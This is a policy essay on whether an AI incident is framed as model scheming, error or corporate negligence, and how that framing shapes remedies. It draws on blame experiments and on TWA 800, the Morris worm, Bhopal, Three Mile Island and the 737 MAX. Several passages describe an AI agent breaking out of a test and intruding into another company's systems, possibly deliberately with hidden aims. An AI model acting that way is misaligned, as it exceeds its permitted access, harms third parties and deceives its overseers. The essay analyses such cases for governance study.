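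For assigning responsibility, the company is the better choice of actor. Stone's categories are useful in politics because they identify someone who can pay, change course or go to prison, and a model can do none of these in the ordinary sense. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but people do those things to it. For preventing the next incident, though, the model's place in the table matters a great deal, as the social media example shows. Repairing an address list will stop one kind of agent but not one that tries to get back in.

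Intentional causes normally call for punishment, but when the story places a model in the intentional cell, there is nobody to punish. The remaining remedy is control, through limits on building such systems and means of stopping them. The story also lets the developer blame something other than itself, much as the sabotage theory did for Union Carbide. Nguyen and colleagues see this danger in talk of "rogue" agents. The defence is weaker for an AI company, however, because the company built and trained the model it is blaming, as a lawyer for the victim would point out.

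### What each reading should lead to

If causal stories shape remedies, the scheming, error and negligence readings of an AI incident should have different consequences. The table below lists the expected consequences, which are inferences from Stone's argument rather than findings. What people did after the July 2026 intrusion can support or weaken these inferences.

| | Scheming reading | Error reading | Negligence reading |
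|---|---|---|---|
| Likely culprit | The model, and highly capable AI in general | A faulty system or a badly designed test | The company and its managers |
| Legal remedy | Limits on developing the most capable models; powers to shut them down | Technical standards, testing rules and incident reports | Damages, fines and a legal duty of care |
| Responsible agency | A security agency or a new AI regulator | A standards body or an accident investigator | Courts, prosecutors and consumer protection agencies |
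| Company response | Pause some work; watch models for signs of hidden aims | Repair the fault; change the task and how it is scored | Compensate the victim; discipline or retrain staff; guard its legal position |
| Research priority | Detecting deception and hidden aims | Reliability, and goals that are harder to game | Audits, safety management and how organisations miss warnings |

Almost any company whose model broke into another company's computers would strengthen its containment, whatever it believed the cause was, so that response would do little to test these predictions. A pause in training would be better evidence, because a company would have little reason to pause if it thought the problem was a single faulty setting. In law, the sharpest contrast is between a power to switch off the model itself and a right for victims to sue the company.

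The row on agencies is probably the weakest, because governments tend to give a new problem to whichever body already has the staff and legal powers for something similar. Jasanoff also argues that countries have their own established ways of deciding what caused a disaster. She observes that American officials, who can expect a challenge in court, prefer methods that look objective, such as numerical risk assessment. Two countries could agree that a model had schemed and still assign the case to very different agencies.

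People can also combine readings, or pair one reading with a remedy usually tied to another. Someone who believes that a model schemed and that its developer ignored the warnings would want both shutdown powers and damages, and a law with both would be hard to attribute to either reading. Someone who holds the error reading might still want strict limits on development, because a machine that makes mistakes can be as dangerous as a hostile one.

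### When the remedy comes first

The choice of remedy may instead come before the story about the cause. Many people in politics know what they want long before a disaster, and choose whichever account of the disaster supports it. Outside AI, for example, many provisions of the Patriot Act had supporters long before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

There is plenty of evidence for the objection in AI policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that advocates who worry about existential risk push for centralised control, that "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, reject regulation, and that some critical scholars regard reform as futile. All three groups held these positions before the summer of 2026. An intrusion would probably not lead many of the first group to conclude that AI needed less control. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024)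 likewise describes people in AI policy strategically promoting accounts that define the problem and the solution together.

Stone would accept much of this objection. In her later book *Policy Paradox*, she writes that causal theories in politics are "neither right nor wrong" and that the opposing sides portray issues strategically. She never supposed that politicians establish a cause and then derive a policy from it. But her argument requires that the contest between stories affects who wins, so the objection succeeds if the same side would have won with any story or with none.

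The parties to the Bhopal case settled without agreeing on what had caused the disaster, although Jasanoff, who uses the case as an example, calls identifying causes a prerequisite for targeting remedies. Union Carbide paid $470 million in 1989 under a settlement that the Indian Supreme Court brokered. But people's view of the cause still affected which remedy they wanted. Those who blamed the company wanted criminal charges most of all, and India dropped the charges in exchange for the money. When Jasanoff visited Bhopal in 2004, one of these people told her that the case would not close until the man who had been chief executive in 1984 had spent at least one symbolic day in jail.

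A more modest version of Stone's argument survives the objection fairly well. Remedies may exist in advance, but there are usually several, and the story that prevails influences which one a legislature chooses and how it changes the text. The American oil spill bill began as a scheme for liability and compensation, but the Act passed after the Exxon Valdez spill also dealt with hulls and response plans, which fitted the story of a badly protected ship and an unprepared industry.

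One way to start testing which account better fits AI is to compare dated drafts of a bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act, whose title suggests a machine that somebody must be able to stop. The drafts could show when its sponsors wrote each provision and what they changed after an incident. If the text hardly changed, the remedy came first. If the sponsors added provisions that address a particular explanation of the cause, the story helped shape the remedy.

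How people respond when the facts change would be even more revealing. Suppose investigators conclude that an apparent case of scheming was really a faulty setting. Advocates who had reasoned from the cause should change their proposals, or at least press them less urgently, while those who had started from the remedy would keep it and look for a new story. One could also follow the same people across several incidents with different causes to see whether their recommendations ever change.

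Experiments could separate the two more cleanly. Researchers could describe the same AI incident to everyone, randomly vary only the stated cause, and ask which law people prefer. Shanahan and colleagues cite research showing that people with strong opinions and a lot of political knowledge use that knowledge to defend what they already believe, so the effect should be largest among those who have not yet taken a side. When an issue is new, that may include most legislators. Such an experiment would measure opinions rather than laws, so researchers would also need to look at the bills that failed. If shutdown powers and liability rules were both ready before an incident and only one passed, the reasons wavering legislators gave at the time would be some of the best evidence.

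## How do people assign blame when a machine causes harm?

Psychologists have run many experiments on how people assign blame when a machine causes harm. They usually give people a short invented story, randomly vary one detail and compare the answers. Most of the stories are about self-driving cars or software that screens job applicants, so applying the results to an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers takes some guesswork.

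### When a person and a machine both fail

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a computer shared control. One drove while the other watched and could take over. When the driver was on a safe course and the one watching took over and swerved into the pedestrian, people blamed whoever had made the mistake, and it hardly mattered whether that was the human or the machine. When the driver headed for the pedestrian and the one watching did nothing, both were at fault, but people blamed the human more.

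| Study | What people read | Number of people | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short story | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short story | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | Short story with a choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Imitation newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Imitation newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

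(In the first three studies the scores combine blame with ratings of who caused the death.)

The difference seems to arise because people blame a machine less when they can also blame a human. In the first study, a computer that was driving received 68 points on average if a second computer was watching it, but 57 if a human was.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will excuse car makers too readily, and suggest that national safety rules may have to compensate. The fifth study only weakly supports this worry. Most demographic groups in it blamed the human more, but the 2.6-point difference is small when both parties score around 66.

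An AI agent that breaks out of a test while its supervisors miss the warnings resembles the crashes in which both the human and the car failed. But the human in the car is a customer, and the researchers counted the car and its manufacturer together as "industry". At an AI company, the careless supervisors work for the manufacturer. If people judge such an incident in the same way, they would place the extra blame on the company's staff, which would favour interpreting the incident as negligence.

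### Outrage depends on motive

People also seem less angry at a machine than at a person who does the same thing. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told people about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had given women low ratings. Among 770 people, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which accounted for the whole gap in outrage in the statistical analysis.

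The gap is fairly robust but not always large. The first 240 people in that study showed no significant difference, so the researchers recruited more. Five further studies found a gap, though it was only about a quarter of a standard deviation in one with about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. The gap also appeared among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, and it was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

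To test whether motive drives outrage, Bigman and colleagues varied what people knew about the algorithm's programmers. When the software came from a company known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as for a human (5.85). It fell to 4.96 when the software came from a company that women had founded and that paid both sexes equally. The researchers acknowledge that people may simply have been angry at the sexist company.

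If people judge machines less harshly because machines seem to have no motives, an incident described as an AI system scheming should provoke more outrage than one described as an error, because scheming implies a motive. This is an inference, since nobody in these studies read about a machine with secret aims.

In the closest test of framing, Bigman and colleagues told some people that a hiring algorithm was like a human being, with tastes and opinions, and told others that it was a mathematical tool. The humanlike description raised the prejudice people saw in the algorithm from 46 to 60 out of 100. Outrage stayed at 52, though the researchers had predicted it would rise. They suggest that people are also more trusting and forgiving of a humanlike algorithm, which may have cancelled out the effect of the perceived prejudice. A headline that calls a model "rogue" might therefore convince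 people that it had hostile intentions without making them angrier.

### Does blaming the machine protect its maker?

The experiments provide only limited evidence that an AI company could escape blame by saying "the model did it". Such a defence would resemble Union Carbide's claim that a saboteur caused the Bhopal disaster.

In one of the hiring studies, before people heard about any discrimination, they were more annoyed with a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants than with one that used a human (24 points out of 100, against 11). After they heard about the discrimination, they were about equally outraged at both companies. In another study, people judged the two companies side by side and were slightly less harsh on the one that used the algorithm.

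The algorithm made a bigger difference to judgements of legal liability. A sample of 225 men rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a human had. But the researchers had told them that the law required proof of intentional prejudice, so anyone who doubted that software can be prejudiced had reason to give a lower score. A negligence claim does not depend on intent, so we can infer little from this result about a lawsuit over a carelessly designed test.

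Other research suggests that people look for someone behind the machine to blame. In the crash studies, people blamed the car and the company that designed it by similar amounts. Awad and colleagues think that people who blame the car may have in mind someone who can be punished. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people judged risky decisions by a human, an AI system or a corporation. When the decision caused harm, people blamed the AI system least. Stuart and Kneer argue that people want somebody they can properly hold responsible, such as the system's creator.

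These studies compare a machine with a human. None of them compares a deceitful machine with a faulty one, so they don't test the defence that would matter most after an apparent case of scheming, which is that the model deceived its developer too.

### Results that conflict

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result. Across four studies with 1,252 people in total, participants thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who had discriminated in the same way. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival research groups. The conflicting results leave real doubt about whether people generally see machines as free of bad motives.

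Research on cars is divided too. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong in which 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, especially when the victim died. This may be compatible with the crash studies, because Hong's stories compared a car with a human driver, whereas in the crash studies the two shared control, and people blamed the human more when both had failed. People may blame a machine less when the story also includes a careless human.

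What a news report leaves out could affect whom readers blame as much as the words it uses for the machine. If a report described only what an AI agent did, readers would probably blame the agent, but if it also mentioned that an engineer had ignored two warnings, they could blame the engineer.

### From one system to all of them

Public blame gives much support to limits on the whole AI industry only if it falls on AI in general rather than on one model. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people in total, on how far people generalise from a single failure. In one, a nationally representative US sample of 300 read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated welfare payments in Britain, then rated how likely another algorithm or another person, respectively, was to get social security payments wrong in Arkansas. The average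 rating was 4.81 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person. The gap was similar among people with a background in computing or high technology.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people's belief that algorithms are all much alike. The gap almost disappeared when they told people that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. It also almost disappeared when a human would make the final decision about benefits in the second state.

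After a rival's model misbehaves, AI companies could use both findings by saying that their own models are different and that people oversee them. The experiments probably overstate how well this would work, because participants had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them. Generalising from one system to another can also be reasonable. Welfare software from two contractors may have little in common, but if two AI companies train their models in similar ways, a failure at one is useful evidence about the other.

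Manoli and colleagues studied deliberate harm, rather than errors like those in the welfare cases. Some participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with work. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary, harmless software. In the first experiment, with about 720 Americans, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of other assistants of the same kind, and the effect was similar for chatbots and humans.

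In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. They rated AIs' tendency to act immorally at 2.51 out of 7 after the harmless story and 3.61 after the story of sabotage. The equivalent figures for humans were 4.05 and 4.15, so one bad human hardly affected people's view of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this difference in how much opinions changed a double standard. Even after reading about a malicious AI, though, people rated AIs as less immoral than humans.

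Both errors and deliberate harm by one AI system can affect how people judge others, but these studies cannot show which has the wider effect. They used different questions, and Manoli and colleagues compared deliberate harm only with a harmless act, never with an accident. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study that found people infer too much when an AI system fails at something humans find easy. A silly mistake might therefore convince them that the system was useless rather than dangerous, which would hurt sales but would not obviously lead to new laws.

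### The experiment that would settle more

The most direct test of the three readings would be to vary only the stated cause of an AI incident and ask people which laws they want. None of the closest studies from 2025 and 2026 does this, although such an experiment may exist.

- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to choose between pairs of proposed AI regulations. The proposals vary in their purpose (safety or innovation), in who develops them (governments or technology firms) and in whether they apply nationally or internationally. What varies is therefore the remedy, not the account of an incident.
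- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks people to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm. It also asks about loss of human control. Its examples include a student who copies a wrong answer from an AI system and someone who spreads false AI-generated advice in a health emergency. In both, a person relies on a faulty answer, and no AI system acts against anyone.
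- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. It deals directly with regulation, but a survey of existing attitudes cannot show what a particular story about an incident would change.

A better experiment would use the same intrusion, victim and losses in every version. It should vary the model's behaviour and the company's separately, because a company can be negligent whether or not its model schemed. The model could have acted deliberately and hidden it, made a mistake, or left no clear explanation, and the company could have ignored warnings or taken reasonable care. Bigman and colleagues recruited about 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a small difference between two groups, so six groups, one for each version,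 would need about 2,400.

Participants would say how much they blamed the model, its supervisors and the company, and how strongly they supported specific laws, such as a power to shut models down, compulsory testing standards and a right for victims to sue. If Deborah Stone's argument about causal stories is right, the deliberate version should raise support for shutdown powers even when the company was careful, and the version with ignored warnings should raise support for lawsuits whatever the model did. If every version produced the same preferences, the incident itself would matter more than the story about its cause.

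### A paragraph in a survey and months of news

Even that experiment would measure quick survey answers rather than settled public opinion. Participants in these studies, often paid less than a dollar, read a few paragraphs in which the researchers told them what had happened. After a real incident, people usually argue about the cause, and early reports can be wrong. After the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for it.

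Awad and colleagues note that upsetting details in news reports can skew people's judgement, and that opinion articles and community leaders shape public reaction. One reason they give for trusting invented stories is that these seem to predict how participants judge other people better than what participants would do themselves. But their results shrank from 17 points in the first study to under 3 in the national sample.

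A small difference in blame might fade within a week, or it might grow if newspapers and politicians repeated the same story for months. Manoli and colleagues measured opinions only once and recommend checking them again after weeks or months. Polls taken after the July 2026 intrusion reflect real news, but nobody randomly assigned people to hear one version of it, which makes the effect of framing hard to isolate.

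## What happened when it was unclear whether a disaster was an attack or an accident?

After a disaster, officials often have to act before anyone knows the cause. In 1996 the US government tightened airport security after a jet exploded, but investigators later found no sign of a bomb. In 1988 a student released a computer program that did more damage than he said he had intended. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, the company behind the plant blamed a saboteur, but its critics held the company responsible.

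### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 bound for Paris exploded off Long Island soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Several witnesses reported seeing a missile or its trail, and a bomb had destroyed another American 747 over Lockerbie, Scotland, less than eight years earlier. Officials suspected terrorism first, according to *Boeing 747-100*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FBI therefore led the investigation jointly with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which normally investigates crashes alone. They treated every piece of wreckage as possible evidence of a crime.

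Not knowing the cause probably increased the pressure on politicians. Brookings' *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (2016) argues that the press pays more attention to a disaster when its cause is mysterious, and that people's faith in flying depends on learning why a plane crashed. Within days of the crash, a CBS News poll found that 83% of regular fliers wanted airlines and the government to spend more on safety, even if tickets cost more. Politicians could not tell from that result whether to spend the money on bomb detectors or on fuel tanks.

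Eight days after the crash of TWA Flight 800, President Clinton (1996), in *Remarks Announcing Measures To Improve Aviation Safety and Security*, said that nobody yet knew whether the cause was mechanical failure or sabotage, and asked Americans not to jump to conclusions. He announced that more luggage would be screened and searched by hand, and that crews would have to inspect every plane flying to or from the United States before departure. He also asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission that would report on security within 45 days and plan the use of new explosives detectors. Clinton argued that the government should not wait to relieve public concern, and said that other safety measures might follow if the cause turned out to be mechanical.

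The Gore Commission made 20 security recommendations on 9 September. They included buying explosives detectors, adding 114 teams of bomb-sniffing dogs and using computers to select passengers for extra checks. The commission also wanted to assess anti-missile defences for airliners "whether or not" a missile had hit Flight 800, because missiles had brought down passenger planes in other countries. According to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), Congress provided more than $400 million in October for the new measures.

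On 9 October, twelve weeks after the crash, Clinton signed a law that built on the recommendations. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Enacts Tougher Airport Security Measures* quotes his promise that Americans "will not only feel safer, they will be safer". The *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996) record that he also told the audience officials were still investigating the cause. One part of the law made sense whether the crash was an attack or an accident. Relatives of the victims had asked for a single federal office to help families after a crash, and the law gave that job to the NTSB.

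Evidence against an attack built up slowly. By December 1996 investigators had recovered 95% of the wreckage and found little to support the theory of a bomb or missile. The FBI ended its criminal inquiry in November 1997. In August 2000 the NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over The Atlantic Ocean* concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the tank at the centre of the wings. The tank was almost empty, with about 50 gallons of fuel at the bottom. Air conditioning units underneath had run for about two and a half hours on a warm day, heating the tank and evaporating more of the fuel. The NTSB could not be certain what had ignited the vapour. The most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage through the wiring of the fuel gauge.

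Rules that addressed this cause took much longer than the security law. The NTSB had urged the FAA in December 1996 to make fuel tanks less flammable, but the FAA dealt with ignition first. Its rule of May 2001 required manufacturers to show that nothing in their fuel tank designs could start an explosion. Airlines had until December 2004 to adopt the accompanying maintenance programmes, and the FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) then gave them four more years.

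In 2005 the FAA proposed that airlines also reduce the vapour itself. The industry objected to the cost, according to 6abc's *US unveils new rule on airplane fuel tanks*. The final rule came in July 2008, twelve years after the crash. Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) reports that airlines had a further nine years to refit 2,730 planes built since 1991, whereas the jet that exploded dated from 1971.

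The mistaken suspicion of terrorism explains at most part of this delay. In the late 1990s an FAA advisory committee judged that the military's method, which replaces much of the oxygen in a fuel tank with nitrogen, was too heavy, unreliable and expensive for airliners. Military systems kept oxygen at or below about 9%, but FAA tests later showed that 12% was low enough for airliners, which made cheaper equipment possible. An earlier accident suggests that a technical explanation would not have guaranteed quick action. In 1990 the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines 737 exploded on the ground in Manila and killed eight people. The FAA account lists only one precaution that followed, a limit on running the fuel pumps of 737s when the centre tank was empty.

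### Were the security measures useful anyway?

A measure can be worthwhile even if the event that prompted it had a different cause. Many people in aviation already thought that American airport security lagged behind Europe's. It is less clear whether the 1996 measures were worth their cost.

Five months after the crash, the economist Robert Hahn estimated in *The Cost of Antiterrorist Rhetoric* that arriving at the airport half an hour earlier would cost passengers about $9 billion a year in lost time. He calculated that even if the measures ended airline terrorism, each life saved would cost more than $200 million. The FAA valued a life at $2.3 million when it assessed its own rules. Hahn also expected about 60 more road deaths a year, because some people would drive instead of flying.

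These figures depend heavily on the half-hour delay, and Hahn accepted that the real delay might be shorter. They are also based on the assumption that terrorists would kill about as many people in future as they had since 1982. Hahn could not rule out a dramatic increase, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 brought one.

The 9/11 attackers hijacked planes instead of bombing them. By then the FAA had completed 24 of the 27 security recommendations the Gore Commission had assigned to it, according to the agency's former head (Garvey, 2003, *Statement of Jane Garvey to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*). But the 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* points out that the Gore Commission had concentrated overwhelmingly on explosives. The passenger selection programme it had supported picked out at least nine of the 19 hijackers, but this affected only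 their checked luggage, and several of the nine had not checked any. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that the programme gave no defence against the hijackers' weapons and tactics.

The first interpretation of Flight 800 only partly explains this. Security officials had good reason to worry about bombs whatever had caused the crash. Bombs on planes had killed far more people than hijackings had, and in 1995 police in Manila had uncovered a plot to bomb as many as twelve American airliners. The government was also already testing explosives detectors at airports in San Francisco and Atlanta.

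The Flight 800 crash gave people who wanted better bomb detection a chance to get it. Birkland saw the same pattern after September 11. The 1996 measures could not reflect much learning from Flight 800, because investigators did not yet know what had caused the crash.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a program began copying itself across the internet, which then connected perhaps 60,000 computers, many at universities and research laboratories. A common but rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 of them. It slowed many of those until they were unusable. Nobody knew at first who had released it or whether it would destroy data. Early on 3 November a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center warned colleagues that they were under attack.

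Within days the story became one of an experiment gone wrong. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written the worm (a program that spreads by itself) and released it deliberately, but he said he had meant it to spread quietly and expose weak security. He had tried to limit how many copies ran on each computer, but badly misjudged how well the limit would work. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. A Cornell inquiry later found that he had been reckless but had not meant to destroy data.

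The government's main practical response did not depend on what Morris had intended. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to give people somewhere to turn in a computer emergency and to help experts share warnings and fixes. The center was needed because during the worm's spread, many administrators had disconnected their computers to protect them and then could not easily receive the fixes others had found, a problem that a hostile attack would also have caused.

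Intent mattered more in court. In January 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against computer break-ins. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that they had to prove only that he had intentionally accessed computers without authorisation, so his conviction could stand even though the damage was inadvertent in Deborah Stone's sense.

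Morris was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. In 1994 Congress changed this part of the law to distinguish people who intended damage from those who were reckless about it. So a person's intent, which the court had largely been able to avoid considering in Morris's case, now affected how severe the punishment should be.

An approach like the appeals court's could make it easier to deal with an intrusion by an AI agent, because nobody would have to settle whether the agent meant harm. A court would still have to decide which person or company was responsible for the intrusion, and whether anyone there had intended it.

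### Bhopal

When gas escaped at Bhopal in December 1984, most people treated the leak as an industrial accident. It killed thousands, and Jasanoff puts the number of people left permanently injured or disabled at up to 150,000. Union Carbide first stressed that its Indian subsidiary managed the plant with local staff. By 1986 it was also arguing that the leak was an attack, in which an employee had deliberately put water into the tank. The company stood to benefit from this explanation.

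The fullest case for sabotage came in a 1988 paper by Ashok Kalelkar of the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Kalelkar argued that routine pipe cleaning could not have sent enough water into the tank. He pointed to a missing pressure gauge, altered logs and workers' recollections of a hose as signs that somebody had connected water directly to the tank and that others had covered it up. But much of this evidence came from interviews held long after the event, Union Carbide was paying for the investigation, and Indian prosecutors never charged anyone with sabotage.

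Critics of the company thought that water had entered during the cleaning because workers had not fitted a metal disc to seal off the pipe. The critics had strong evidence that the plant was in poor condition. The refrigeration unit for cooling the chemical was off, the tower for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the equipment for neutralising the gas was on standby. The plant also stored a great deal of the chemical in large tanks, and managers had cut staff.

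Even if the sabotage theory were true, Union Carbide could still have been negligent, because sabotage could explain how water got into the tank but not why the safety equipment was out of use that night. Birkland, writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, warns that a wish to deflect blame from the powerful can distort explanations offered after a disaster. A company's claim of sabotage therefore deserves particular care, although a motive for making the claim does not show that it is false.

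Some disputes about the cause affected treatment immediately. Victims and some doctors believed that the gas had broken down into cyanide in people's bodies, and victims reported that thiosulfate, a cyanide antidote, relieved their symptoms. Jasanoff recounts that government experts rejected the idea, and that the authorities blocked distribution of the drug and arrested doctors who offered it. Nobody had studied low doses of the gas well enough to settle the argument. The episode left survivors distrustful of officials for decades.

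India gave its government the sole right to represent the victims and sued in New York, where a federal judge ruled that Indian courts should hear the case. India dropped the criminal charges as part of the 1989 settlement, but its Supreme Court restored them in 1991. In 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, a court in Bhopal found seven Indian former officials of the subsidiary guilty of causing death by negligence. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's former chief executive, never stood trial.

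Congress responded separately, because it was concerned with what might happen near American plants. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia in August 1985 sent more than 100 people to hospital and made the danger seem much closer. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act as part of a law renewing the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The Act did nothing for the people of Bhopal, but it required American communities to prepare emergency plans and companies to report hazardous chemicals they stored or released. People living near a chemical plant can use this information whether a leak is caused by sabotage or a faulty valve.

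### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Time after the event | Did it fit the cause? | Was it useful anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport security after Flight 800 | 8 days for the first orders, 12 weeks for the law | No | Perhaps against bombs, at a high cost |
| Fuel tank rules after Flight 800 | Nearly 5 years for ignition, 12 years for vapour | Yes | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Weeks | It did not depend on the author's intent | Yes |
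| US right-to-know law after Bhopal | 22 months | It did not depend on how the water got in | Yes, for Americans |
| Indian settlement over Bhopal | Just over 4 years | The parties never agreed on the cause | Partly, but many victims found it inadequate |

After the Flight 800 crash, the government acted fastest on the theory that it was an attack, which proved to be wrong. Congress provided $400 million for security within three months, while airlines were still objecting to the cost of safer fuel tanks nine years later. Politics and engineering may explain this difference as much as the interpretation of the crash does. Taxpayers paid for the initial security equipment, whereas the fuel tank rule put costs directly on airlines and manufacturers. Bomb detectors were also already available, but there was not yet a practical system for using nitrogen to make airliners' fuel tanks less flammable.

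These three cases were chosen because people disputed the cause and governments then acted, so they can't show how often early remedies address the wrong problem. They leave out disasters after which officials waited, and those whose first explanation turned out to be right. They also can't show what governments would have done if people had first believed something else. If investigators had blamed TWA Flight 800's fuel tank on the first day, Congress might have passed a fuel tank law in 1996, or it might have considered the matter too technical and left it to the FAA. A better test would compare many disasters of similar size and type that differed mainly in what people first believed about them.

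Even so, the cases suggest that officials can adopt some remedies before they know what caused an AI incident, because those remedies make sense under several explanations. A place to report emergencies was one such remedy in 1988. A duty to report AI incidents quickly would probably be worth having whether a model had schemed or made a mistake. Limits on developing more capable models depend more on what people think the incident revealed, so acting on a mistaken interpretation would do more harm.

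Waiting is risky too. If a bomb had destroyed Flight 800 and the government had waited for the NTSB's report before acting, passengers would have been exposed to the same kind of attack for four more years. Clinton's decision to act while the cause was unknown was therefore defensible. Committing hundreds of millions of dollars in October was harder to justify, when officials still did not know whether there had been an attack and had given the public little evidence that the new measures would prevent one.

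## What happened when the choice was between blaming an operator, a machine or a company?

Most accidents involving complex machines raise no suspicion of an attack, so people argue about whether to blame the person at the controls, the machine or the company behind both. Investigators faced that question after a nuclear accident, two airliner crashes and two collisions involving self-driving cars.

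### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island stopped working. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out when the valve received its signal to close, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. A gauge also seemed to show that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor core melted.

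The operators were easy to blame because the accident would probably have been minor if they had left the emergency pumps alone. By 15 May, the chairman of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had publicly pointed to human error, according to *NRC's Operator Licensing Program* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. In its October report, the commission agreed that the operators had turned a small fault into a serious accident, but it also examined why they had acted as they did. Their training had prepared them poorly for emergencies, the written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. MIT Technology Review quotes Kemeny's story about a manufacturer's head of training, who was proud of having stopped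 engineers from teaching operators because nobody could understand the engineers.

Others could also have warned the operators. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, told colleagues that the same mistake at full power could be far worse, but the company sent no clear warning to Three Mile Island.

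The Kemeny Commission decided that the fundamental problems were with people, including managers and regulators as well as operators, rather than with equipment. The distinction is not always clear, since a badly designed control panel is equipment that leads people to make mistakes. According to GAO's later review, *Three Mile Island*, most other investigators agreed that several causes had combined. The NRC had known about many of the weaknesses for some time but had not considered most of them important.

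The NRC then required better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. By the end of 1979 the industry had also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams that include staff from other plants to examine how a plant is run, and it shares the results with company executives but not with the public. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant might have led the government to close every plant.

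Congress did less. It required emergency plans, but the Kemeny Commission's proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator failed. The chairman gained only some extra powers. Birkland argues that this was because nuclear politics was already polarised. Supporters of nuclear power could point out that the plant had released little radiation, and opponents could reply that it had come close to catastrophe, so few people changed sides.

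*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a more positive view of the response, arguing that the public demanded stricter regulation and got it. Both accounts can be right, because most of the new rules came from a regulator that already had the power to make them. That may also be why *Three Mile Island*, by Walker, a historian of the NRC, calls the accident the most important event in the agency's field in fifty years. A polarised Congress would matter more after an AI incident, since the United States has no AI regulator with comparable powers.

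### Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high. In response, an automatic system called MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. They had probably never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval.

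Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the pilots, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that directed pilots to an existing emergency procedure but did not mention MCAS. The FAA deleted a reference to MCAS from its own directive before issuing it the next day, and later said the unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information. Later that month, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS was "just a little bit of software" and that a trained pilot was part of the system.

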